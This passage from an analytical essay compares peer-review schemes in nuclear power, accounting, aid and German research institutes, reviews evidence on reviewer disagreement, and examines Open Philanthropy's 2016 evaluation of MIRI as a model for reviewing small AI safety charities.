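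Letting firms choose their reviewers made matters worse. Löhlein describes research showing that firms were more likely to change their reviewer after a bad opinion. Another study compared 407 firms' last peer reviews with their first PCAOB inspections. Firms that had picked their own reviewers had received more lenient reviews, relative to the later inspections. In one survey, almost half the firms admitted working on the documents for selected audits before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewers saw. In another survey, over a third of reviewed firms in one part of the scheme and nearly two-thirds in the other called the process more "cosmetic" than "substantial".

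In reviews that firms passed, the average number of weaknesses found fell from about three in the early 1980s to about one by 2003. Firms may have improved, but they had also had twenty years to learn what reviewers look for, and the figures can't distinguish between these effects.

Public inspection has some disadvantages compared with peer review. Lennox and Pittman found that the PCAOB used the old peer reviews to pick out weaker firms for its first inspections, so it evidently thought the reviews were useful. The PCAOB publishes weaknesses in a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within a year, which leaves clients knowing less than they did under peer review. Many firms that did badly have complained that inspectors misunderstood their work. Löhlein reports that researchers often describe the move to public inspection as trading some expertise for independence.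 Most of the evidence links both systems with better audits, but several early studies compared firms that had volunteered for review with firms that had not, and the volunteers may already have been better.

### Governments that give aid

The Development Assistance Committee (DAC) is a group of about thirty donor governments within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and its members have reviewed one another's aid programmes since the 1960s. Officials from two member countries examine a third, and the OECD's permanent staff organise the review and do much of the writing. Each country is reviewed about every five or six years.

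The country under review first describes its aid programme in a memorandum. The examiners interview ministers, officials and charities in its capital, and usually visit a country that receives its aid, where they can ask the recipients how the programme works in practice. They look at how the donor decides where its money goes, how it manages projects and whether its other policies undermine its aid. The committee discusses the findings with the donor in Paris and publishes a report. OECD staff check on progress about halfway to the next review.

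If a country ignores the report, the committee cannot fine it or cut its budget, and voters rarely hear about the review. The scheme relies on embarrassment in front of other governments, and on officials who already want a change and can use the report to argue for it at home. This can work for small administrative reforms. The OECD's counts show that countries often carry out many earlier recommendations, but not whether they would have made the changes anyway.

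The reviews have had much less influence on bigger questions, such as how much aid to give. A government that has decided to cut aid has no strong reason to care what other donors' aid officials think. For decades the reviews have urged countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, a target most members have accepted. In 2024 only four members reached it, and the average was about a third of one per cent. The United States, which never accepted the target, had a review in 2022 and closed its main aid agency in 2025.

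### Research institutes

A laboratory is much more like an AI safety group than a power station is. Germany's Max Planck Society runs more than 80 institutes, mostly for basic research, and each has an advisory board of scientists from outside the Society, many of them from abroad. The board visits about every three years. It reads the institute's account of its work, hears from the directors and younger researchers, and reports to the Society's president on the quality of the research and the use of resources. At every second review, the Society also compares institutes in related fields. This helps the president because a specialist on a single board may think an institute excellent without knowing what a related institute did with the same money.

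The Leibniz Association, which brings together another hundred or so German institutes, has a more formal system with larger consequences. A group of independent experts visits each institute at least once every seven years and writes a report, to which the institute can reply. The Association's senate then publishes a recommendation to the federal and state governments on whether to keep funding the institute. If the senate has serious doubts, it can ask for another review after three or four years.

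Institutes have reason to take these evaluations seriously. The HWWA, an economics institute in Hamburg, lost its public funding after a critical evaluation and closed at the end of 2006, though another institution took over its library. Most evaluations end with a recommendation to continue. This might be because the threat of losing funding keeps institutes good, or because reviewers are reluctant to put their colleagues out of work. Outsiders have no obvious way to tell which.

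Both German systems are outside reviews, not reciprocal ones. They suggest that experts can examine research that has no customers, and that it helps to have different people judge the science and decide the funding. They offer weaker evidence that the experts' judgements are right. Casterella and colleagues could compare the accountants' reviews with malpractice claims, but nobody has a similar record of the discoveries an institute would have made under different directors.

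### Which of these conditions could small charities meet?

The main differences between the schemes are set out below, alongside the position of a handful of small research charities.

| | Nuclear plants | US accounting firms, before 2002 | Aid donors | Leibniz institutes | Small research charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's failure hurt the rest? | Severely | Yes, but rivals gain its clients | Very little | Very little | A scandal does; poor research mostly doesn't |
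| Who runs the scheme? | INPO's permanent staff | The professional body | OECD staff | The Association's evaluation staff | A part-time convenor, at best |
| Who chooses the reviewers? | INPO | Usually the reviewed firm | The committee and its staff | The Association | A convenor could |
| What follows a bad review? | Dearer insurance, pressure from chief executives, suspension | Some loss of clients | Embarrassment | Possible loss of funding | Whatever the funders decide |
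| Can anyone check the reviewers' judgement later? | Often, from plants' safety records | Sometimes, from claims and corrected accounts | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

Nuclear companies have a reason to be honest with one another because an accident at one can harm them all, but shared risk isn't enough to ensure honesty. Accounting firms shared a risk too, and all of them lost the right to regulate themselves because of Andersen's collapse. That loss was hard to foresee, though, and the surviving firms took on Andersen's clients. A nuclear company would gain much less from a rival's meltdown and would probably lose a great deal.

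A scandal at one AI safety group can hurt the others. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the disgrace of its founder, a large donor, damaged the reputation of the whole effective altruism movement. But if a group spends three years on a useless line of research, other groups hardly suffer, and one of them may get its next grant instead. So the groups share an interest in catching fraud and mistreatment of staff, but have a much weaker one in catching wasted effort, which is what donors most need to know about.

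No group of small charities could afford anything like INPO. Its budget is about $5 million per member, which is more than many research charities spend in total. A convenor could do the essential administrative work for far less, but would have neither continuous data on each group nor the standing to confront a group's board. The convenor would also depend on the groups' goodwill. INPO can suspend a member that won't cooperate, and this is a serious threat because every other operator belongs. A charity could leave a voluntary scheme, and the worst-run charities would have the most reason to. The accountants had that problem for more than ten years, and solved it only when the government threatened to step in.

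A large funder could play a similar role by expecting its grantees to take part and, like the nuclear insurer, attaching consequences to the results. Reviewers can share a report with one interested party while keeping it from the public, as INPO does, apparently without making staff too guarded to talk. But sharing reports with a funder would be riskier. The nuclear companies own their insurer, and a bad score raises their premiums, whereas a charity with one main funder could lose most of its income, so its staff would have much more reason to hide problems. It might be safer for the funder to see only whether, a year later, the group had dealt with the panel's main recommendations. The group would then have to respond to criticism but would not be punished for admitting a problem.

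Other features of the stronger schemes would take little effort to adopt. The convenor can refuse requests for a friendlier panel next time, which closes the loophole that accounting firms used most. The panel can choose which projects to examine, rather than leaving the choice to the group. It can also watch people at work, as INPO's teams do, by sitting in on a research meeting or a decision about which project to stop. A group that struggles with a task can borrow someone for a week from another group that does it well. For a charity with ten staff, that might be more useful than the written report.

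The accounting evidence also complicates the advice to keep competitors off the panel. In the example of the six groups, the convenor removed the reviewer from B because B and C wanted the same grant. Removing that reviewer protects C from sabotage, but Hilary and Lennox's results suggest that it may also exclude the person most willing to point out C's faults. The convenor could instead ask B for a written list of concerns and have the outsider check each one. B would then have no say in the verdict, and the outsider would drop any complaint that B could not support with evidence.

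## What can reviewers learn about a research group's efficacy?

A review panel could try to judge an AI safety group's management, the quality of its research, its choice of problems, and how much it reduces the risk from AI. Panels can learn a good deal about management and somewhat less about research quality. Informed people disagree so deeply about which problems are the right ones that a panel's verdict on that choice may depend mostly on who its members are. Donors care most about how much the group reduces the risk, but nobody can observe this.

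### Management and staff

Within a few weeks, a panel can learn whether staff know their priorities, whether projects finish on time, who has left and why, and what managers did about the last project that failed. Much of this takes no knowledge of AI. For example, an experienced manager from almost any organisation could have spotted a problem that came up in MIRI's public Q&A (MIRI, 2016). Asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, Malo Bourgon, its new chief operating officer, admitted to delegating too little, which had set several projects back by months.

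Fellow researchers have more of an advantage in judging whether people suit their jobs. Another questioner asked whether MIRI had thought of hiring a senior mathematician to supervise its researchers. Soares replied that MIRI had decided against it because a shortage of good technical writers, not a lack of supervision, was holding the research back. A donor has no way to tell whether he was right. Someone who has led a team of mathematicians could ask the junior staff how long they spend stuck and who helps them, and would know which answers are normal.

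In his reply to Wiblin, Soares mentioned plans for an independent evaluation of MIRI's organisational efficacy later in 2016, which he distinguished from a review of its research. He expected the evaluation to be useful to MIRI's administrators and prospective donors. It would probably have helped donors more to rule out a badly run group than to identify one doing valuable research. A group that keeps losing its best people is unlikely to do good research for long, but a well-run group can still spend years on a useless problem.

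### How far do experts agree about research?

Reviewers can read a group's papers, check its proofs and run its code. Specialists do this much better than donors, and a specialist from a university may do it as well as one from a neighbouring group. However, specialists often disagree with one another.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested its reviewers twice. In 2014 its organisers gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of 166. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the committees disagreed about 203, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and if they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Each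 committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special prominence and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Some of the disagreement was harmless. The organisers showed the people in charge of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

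In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the scores from 2014. They split each score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity was removed, the shared view of quality accounted for about half of the remaining variation, or 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27).

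They also checked whether the scores predicted how often other researchers would cite the papers over the next seven years. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. So the reviewers showed some ability to recognise weak papers but none to rank good ones. Citations partly measure fashion, and papers of similar quality are harder to rank, but some of the mistakes were large. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

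### Do grant reviewers do better?

Grant reviewers have a task closer to an organisational review, because they judge a plan and the people who will carry it out. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on what it proposed. This was a hard test of agreement, because the NIH had eventually funded all of the applications (Biocompare, *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*), so none of them can have been terrible. But a separate experiment with 412 scientists and 48 applications, half of which the NIH had not funded, also found low agreement.

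Discussion made NIH grant reviewers look more reliable than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels. The members had persuaded one another without getting closer to other panels' decisions. A unanimous report on a research group therefore deserves less trust than its unanimity suggests, unless the reviewers wrote down their own judgements before they met.

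The largest recent study is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, who drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single reviewer it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviewers' scores helps. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, then the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

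*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For a panel of three, as in the example of the six groups, this gives a reliability of 0.40 to 0.55. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that three of the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. AI safety groups could hardly supply that many people for each review.

Choosing reviewers more carefully might not help much either. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' own stable tendencies, so a convenor could not fix the problem by leaving out a few unusual reviewers. Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the opposite.

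Some funders report better results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which examines a European Union scheme for researchers, found high agreement among its reviewers. Later figures from the same scheme are mixed. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers 50,727 proposals, each with three reviewers. For a quarter of the proposals, all three scores were within ten points of one another, but for 12%, no two scores were within ten points.

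Grant scores predict later success to some extent. Li and Agha (2015) studied about 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse than average tended to lead to 14% fewer patents, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. A reanalysis found that scores were predictive only in the top 2%. Across the top 20%, where funders make most of their difficult decisions, the better-scored of two grants was the more successful one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best scores may predict success because reviewers can recognise an outstanding plan, or because famous scientists attract both high scores and citations.

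### Why an organisation is harder to judge than a paper

A research group is harder to review than a paper. Reviewers can read all of a finished paper without knowing who wrote it, whereas a group keeps changing, much of its work is never written down, and its reviewers may know many of the staff. Reviewers have also usually seen hundreds of similar papers, but only a handful of other groups are similar enough for a useful comparison.

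Nobody knows how reliable reviews of organisations are. The organisers of NeurIPS could measure disagreement between reviewers because they had thousands of papers and reviewers. To do the same for AI safety groups, a convenor would have to send two independent panels to each of many groups, and the field does not have enough groups or reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence suspected that some reviewers of a paper disagreed because one cared more about rigour and another about originality, and they suggested scoring such qualities separately. An organisation has managers, finances and a strategy as well as research, so a single overall grade would hide even more. A panel should probably assess each of these separately and not give an overall grade.

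The self-assessment has weaknesses too. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median estimate was about 70%, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. If researchers misjudge how others will see their finished papers, and often disagree with their co-authors about them, a panel should not expect staff to give a consistent account of a whole research programme.

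An organisational review does have some advantages, since the panel has weeks to work and can ask questions. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers with a duty to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less, which is a small improvement. More importantly, the panel doesn't have to say which group is best, and reviewers seem to be better at finding faults than at ranking good work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and that greater expertise made no difference. Part of that gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who turn down most applications will often turn down the same ones. But a specific fault is also easier to check than a score. If one reviewer finds a mistake in a proof, the others can check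 it even if they missed it themselves.

### Counting papers instead

Given so much disagreement, a donor might prefer a simple count, such as publications per dollar. The commenter who proposed organisational peer review expected MIRI to do badly on this measure, but thought it might be unfair to a group working in new and unusual areas of science.

Luck is a bigger problem for a small group. Suppose two equally good groups each submit eight papers a year to a conference, and each paper has a one in four chance of getting in. Each group should expect two acceptances, but in any given year it has a 10% chance of getting none and an 11% chance of getting four or more. A donor who compared the groups after one year could easily conclude that one was twice as productive as the other. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers, especially those with only a few years of work, by their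 number of papers at top conferences for much the same reason.

The count also depends on what a group chooses to publish. In *2020 updates and strategy*, MIRI expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and it kept most of its research private by default. Its number of papers per dollar would mainly have reflected that policy. A group that knew donors were counting papers would also spend more time writing them, and Soares already thought in 2016 that MIRI had spent too much time writing up its results.

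Counts can still help reviewers decide what to ask. If a group's budget doubles and it publishes half as much, the panel should ask why, though there may be a good answer.

### Choosing the right problem

Soares had a more basic objection to judging MIRI by its papers. In his reply to Wiblin, listed in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, he said that MIRI's published work would look like "round pegs shoved into square holes" whether MIRI was doing its job well or badly, because it deliberately chose research that companies and universities had little reason to do. He wanted evaluators to look at its targets instead. But MIRI had not yet hit any of the main ones, so judging its progress towards them would take mathematical skill and a lot of time. An evaluator would have to decide whether the small results led towards the big ones, which would usually require understanding why MIRI thought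 the big ones vital.

He is right that if good and bad groups are equally likely to produce odd-looking papers, an odd-looking paper is no evidence either way. But a bad group is more likely to produce papers that contain mistakes or that specialists find trivial, so an expert can still learn something about a group by reading its papers. A group could also use his argument to dismiss any criticism of its papers.

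Outsiders find it harder to judge whether a group has chosen good targets, and they mostly have to rely on expert opinion. When someone asked how a layman could evaluate MIRI, its staff offered a list of signs for and against. Stuart Russell's research group was interested in some of the same topics, but Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that three of MIRI's main topics had much to do with safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought one of MIRI's new results important, but no leading decision theorist had made a significant public endorsement of its work on decision theory. The list was candid, but a layman would still not know which experts to believe.

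The experts could not always say where they differed. When another questioner asked what MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about, Soares replied that the two sides disagreed about that too. He attributed much of the disagreement to mathematical intuitions that neither side could state precisely.

A similar problem came up around 2020, when researchers discussed holding a public review of recent work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the field had two schools, one around MIRI and the other containing nearly everyone else. Both schools' work might well be useful, but neither school expected the other's work to be useful or had a good idea of why it would be. The researcher therefore thought that one school's ratings of the other's work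 would have little to do with its value, and compared the plan to letting biologists decide which physics papers to publish.

Others thought readers could use one school's verdict if they knew whose it was. GiveWell's ratings, for example, are useful to donors who share its aims. The objector did not mind one school recommending papers to its own members, but worried that newcomers would take anything called a review as the judgement of the whole field. One suggestion was to give MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI a block of votes each. The objector expected most of their researchers to decide the review was not worth their time, and said the few likely to take part thought more like MIRI than their colleagues did.

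This is a serious objection to letting a panel rule on whether a group's problem is worth solving, but it applies much less to the rest of a review. A reviewer from either school can check a proof, find out whether anyone uses a piece of software, or see whether a group met its own deadline. A panel could first judge the group's work on the assumption that its general approach is right, then report separately what people from each school think of the approach. Reviewers who all come from the group's own school may share its mistakes, so the panel should include someone from the other. If reviewers from both schools think a project is weak, the group should be concerned.

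### When do advance targets help?

Soares offered a way around some of this with his five-year target for MIRI, "naturalized AIXI", and the five problems it involved. People from different schools can learn something from whether a group hits a target like this, as long as they disagree beforehand about whether it will.

When Soares named the target in 2015, he said that meeting all of it within five years was wildly optimistic, and that he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any one of the problems. By October 2016, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues had developed logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, and maybe three.

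But Soares himself had judged whether the test was passed. He also said the result didn't change MIRI's strategy much, partly because he had already assumed its methods would work, and partly because logical induction was only one step and could not by itself make an AI system safe. Sceptics who had called the problems insoluble should have changed their minds a little, but those who thought the problems irrelevant to safety had no reason to.

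One of MIRI's staff also made a prediction that outsiders could have checked. They gave a 70% chance that, among machine learning researchers who found AIXI useful and spent a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40% would think logical induction at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. A survey could test this without relying on MIRI's judgement.

Before the five years were up, MIRI changed its plans. According to *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its senior staff had come to think human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI continued some of its earlier work but shifted much of its effort to new projects, most of which it kept private. This may have been sensible, but the 2015 targets no longer tested MIRI's main work. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later Soares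 wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, whether the problem was very hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. If the work was done badly, MIRI needed better management, but if the theory was wrong, better management would only have made it fail sooner. Soares had led the organisation throughout and still could not tell, so a panel that visited for two days would probably not have known either. But in 2018, a panel that had promised confidentiality could usefully have asked MIRI to write down what it expected to achieve by the end of 2019, which would have given "steady progress" a definite meaning.

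A target set in advance makes a group easier to review if outsiders can tell whether the group has hit it, and if supporters and critics agree that hitting it would matter. The target should also fall due before the next big funding decision. At the budget MIRI was planning when Soares replied, it would have spent over $7 million while a donor waited four more years for the result. A distant target lets a group postpone judgement, particularly if the group can replace the target or decide for itself what counts as success.

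When research usually fails, missing a target is only weak evidence against a group, even if the target was a good one. Suppose a good group has a 20% chance of hitting an ambitious target and a poor group has a 5% chance. A hit multiplies the odds that the group is good by four, while a miss multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. A donor who started at even odds would still give the group a 46% chance of being good after one miss, and about 30% after five. The donor would learn more from several smaller targets, such as proving a particular theorem within a year or dropping that line of work.

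### The effect on the risk

A group with good managers, sound research and a sensible target might still make no difference if somebody else would have done the same work. In 2016, someone asked MIRI's staff what would make them give up on the organisation. Soares and a colleague both mentioned learning that universities and companies would do the important research anyway.

Peers can help most with this part of the counterfactual because they may have information that few donors could find for themselves. They may know that another group tried the same idea and dropped it, or that a doctoral student elsewhere was about to publish the same result. They often know where a group's staff would otherwise have worked.

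Peers know less about whether anyone will use the research. In 2016, MIRI thought the leading AI teams would probably adopt safety tools that clearly worked, because AI scientists tended to be reasonable people. Engineers on those teams could judge whether this is true better than researchers at another charity could, so the panel should interview some of these engineers.

A reviewer who wanted to estimate the whole effect would have to multiply the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that AI developers use it, the chance that nobody else would have produced it in time, and the resulting reduction in risk. If each guess is typically out by a factor of three and the errors are unrelated, the answer will typically be out by a factor of about nine. If all four errors are in the same direction, it will be out by a factor of 81. A panel would do better to report what it found out about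 each step, including who else was working on the problem, and let donors supply their own guesses for the rest.

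## What did the 2016 review of MIRI find, and how has it held up?

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and people repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend it. Four years later he was running Open Philanthropy and helped decide whether to fund MIRI.

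### The critique of 2012

The Institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI "friendly" goals. Karnofsky thought that such an AI would probably cause a disaster even if 100 experts had checked the theory behind it, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that recommends an action and leaves the user to decide, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

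His criticisms of the organisation were easier to check. It published little for its size, set few goals that outsiders could hold it to, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, or 22% of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's fairly new director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in the Institute's own writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the Institute's favour.

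Karnofsky had worked entirely from public information, which was enough to find faults that the director then admitted, but not to settle the argument about AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he described a fairly dramatic change of mind about the importance of AI risk and about how much weight to give feedback loops when judging a project.

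### How Open Philanthropy examined the research

MIRI called its mathematical research the Agent Foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy asked for results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent four papers and one result, logical induction, that it had not yet written up. Four of the five, including logical induction, concerned "logical uncertainty". The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

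Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them, and that avoided papers one of its own advisers, Paul Christiano, might have helped to write. The selected papers were therefore not simply MIRI's best work. MIRI had also offered "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which a leading AI conference accepted that year, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other criteria.

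Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four papers, with two advisers on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Each paper had two of these outside reviewers, except one that was so specialised it had only one. The outside reviewers judged whether the results were new, well argued and hard to achieve, while the advisers judged whether the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether that agenda would make AI safer.

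MIRI had asked for logical induction to stay confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, heard a presentation and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked often with its staff. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked about management, staffing and budgets. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

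### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda was crucial, but some thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI did them well. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy treated this as a reason to be less sure of its verdict.

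The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to AI that transformed the world within 20 years.

In the review's best-known finding, Open Philanthropy likened the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more. The comparison covered only the work under review. Soares counted about ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas from January 2015 to March 2016, and the reviewers had not read all of them.

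The reviews themselves, published in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), are more informative than the comparison. One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that checks proofs about other proof-checking software. Its outside reviewer thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they did not expect real AI systems to reason by proving theorems.

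Reviewers were much less impressed by a paper on making predictions when the answers arrive late, and the two outside specialists differed widely on how hard the work had been. One found gaps in the main proof and could not confirm the result, but suspected that the proof could be fixed. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the ideas in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

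### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but recommended $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It thought it could have defended any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose one that would signal its view of MIRI.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. It credited MIRI with drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and with helping other people and projects that went on to do useful work. It expected the money to bring more researchers into the field, and thought that somebody should explore unusual approaches. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication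 had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

The technical review's main effect was therefore to limit the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI. It may also have affected other donors. MIRI's fundraiser that autumn closed about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, and one critic suspected that the review had made supporters less keen to give. Soares wondered whether they now expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. Later donations made up the shortfall by 22 December.

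### MIRI's forecast

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI what it expected the reviewers to say. Soares (2016) published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Soares's chance of "good" outside reviews | "Meh" | "Bad" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
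| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear but unexciting |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Minor, with gaps in the proof |

Soares's forecast was fairly good. If the four papers' chances were independent, his numbers implied about a 50% chance that at least one would do well, and one did. He also expected reviewers of the last paper to complain that it ignored standard simplifications, and they did. However, he gave the most successful paper only a 10% chance of doing well, and he said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. MIRI had to add clarifications to the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence", which he conceded was "a bit lax".

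MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had no time for the long conversations needed to see why the work mattered. This was a version of Soares's argument that people should not judge MIRI by its papers. If it was right, unfavourable reviews were only weak evidence against MIRI. Soares gave one paper an 8% chance of good reviews. If that really was the chance for valuable work, an unfavourable review would multiply the odds that the paper was valuable by 0.92, even if worthless work could never get a good review. A donor who had thought the paper 50% likely to be valuable would lower that to 48%.

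But a donor doesn't have to accept the 8%. A group doing poor research would also want donors to believe that reviewers can't recognise good research, so MIRI's warning doesn't show whether its own research was good. The details of the reviews are more useful. The reception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper shows that MIRI's unusual work could impress an outsider with the right background without a long conversation. The gaps in the other proof were real, whatever the reviewers thought of MIRI's aims. Soares also agreed that "Inductive Coherence" was not particularly compelling on its own.

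Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had a different objection to the test. In comments that Open Philanthropy saw before the reviews, he argued that the techniques that eventually make AI safe will probably be simple, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He thought a complicated proof was more likely to mean that MIRI was still confused. If so, the reviewers were wrong to judge a result by how hard it was to get, and difficulty should not have counted in favour of the paper they admired most. Yudkowsky may be right about mathematics, since simple ideas often look obvious afterwards. But many simple ideas are useless, so a donor would still need some other way to recognise the good ones.

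Dewey's part in the review is harder for MIRI to discount. He had worked with MIRI before, had a background in the subject, and had long conversations that the other reviewers did not, but he was still not convinced. Soares took much of the blame. Dewey had asked which failures an AI would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares tried to answer when he should have said that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Midway through, Dewey wrote down his understanding, and Soares discovered that Dewey had misunderstood a great deal.

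Soares and Open Philanthropy had also misunderstood each other about the papers. Soares meant that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that outsiders' opinions of them would be weak evidence, so it gave weight to its advisers' opinions, which surprised him. A panel could avoid both problems by writing out the group's case in the panel's own words at the start and having the group confirm which work should count.

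### A partial dissent

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, still donated to MIRI after reading the review. He shared some of Open Philanthropy's doubts about the agenda but found the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He argued that much of the achievement in a new field is stating a problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy, and that a supervisor helps less when nobody has yet worked out the basics. He knew many mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and thought the reviewed work might match that of the most talented, whereas Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a more ordinary student.

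Steinhardt, one of the advisers, replied that reviewers had cared about how MIRI stated its problems. He pointed to an outside review in which the reviewer asked why MIRI had chosen its particular definition of good reasoning and complained that MIRI did not seem to be thinking about that question. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he had partly misread the review. He said the remaining disagreement was over whether MIRI was building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or had little to explain. Unlike Open Philanthropy, he was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

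He had some grounds for this. He had once thought decision theory irrelevant to AI safety, and MIRI's staff had repeatedly failed to explain something to him before succeeding more than a year later. So they had been right at least once about something they could not yet explain clearly. But he also knew several of them personally, and people are more likely to keep listening to those they like.

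### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

Soon after the review, MIRI published logical induction, which made two of the reviewed papers look better. "Inductive Coherence" described a way to give probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical connections between them. For example, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities must not add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" described a way to learn from patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even without having proved anything about it. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest methods for these two tasks would not work together, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

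Reviewers who read each paper separately could easily miss this conflict. One adviser noticed it and wrote in the review of "Inductive Coherence" that the conflict might be more interesting than the paper, but was still not very optimistic.

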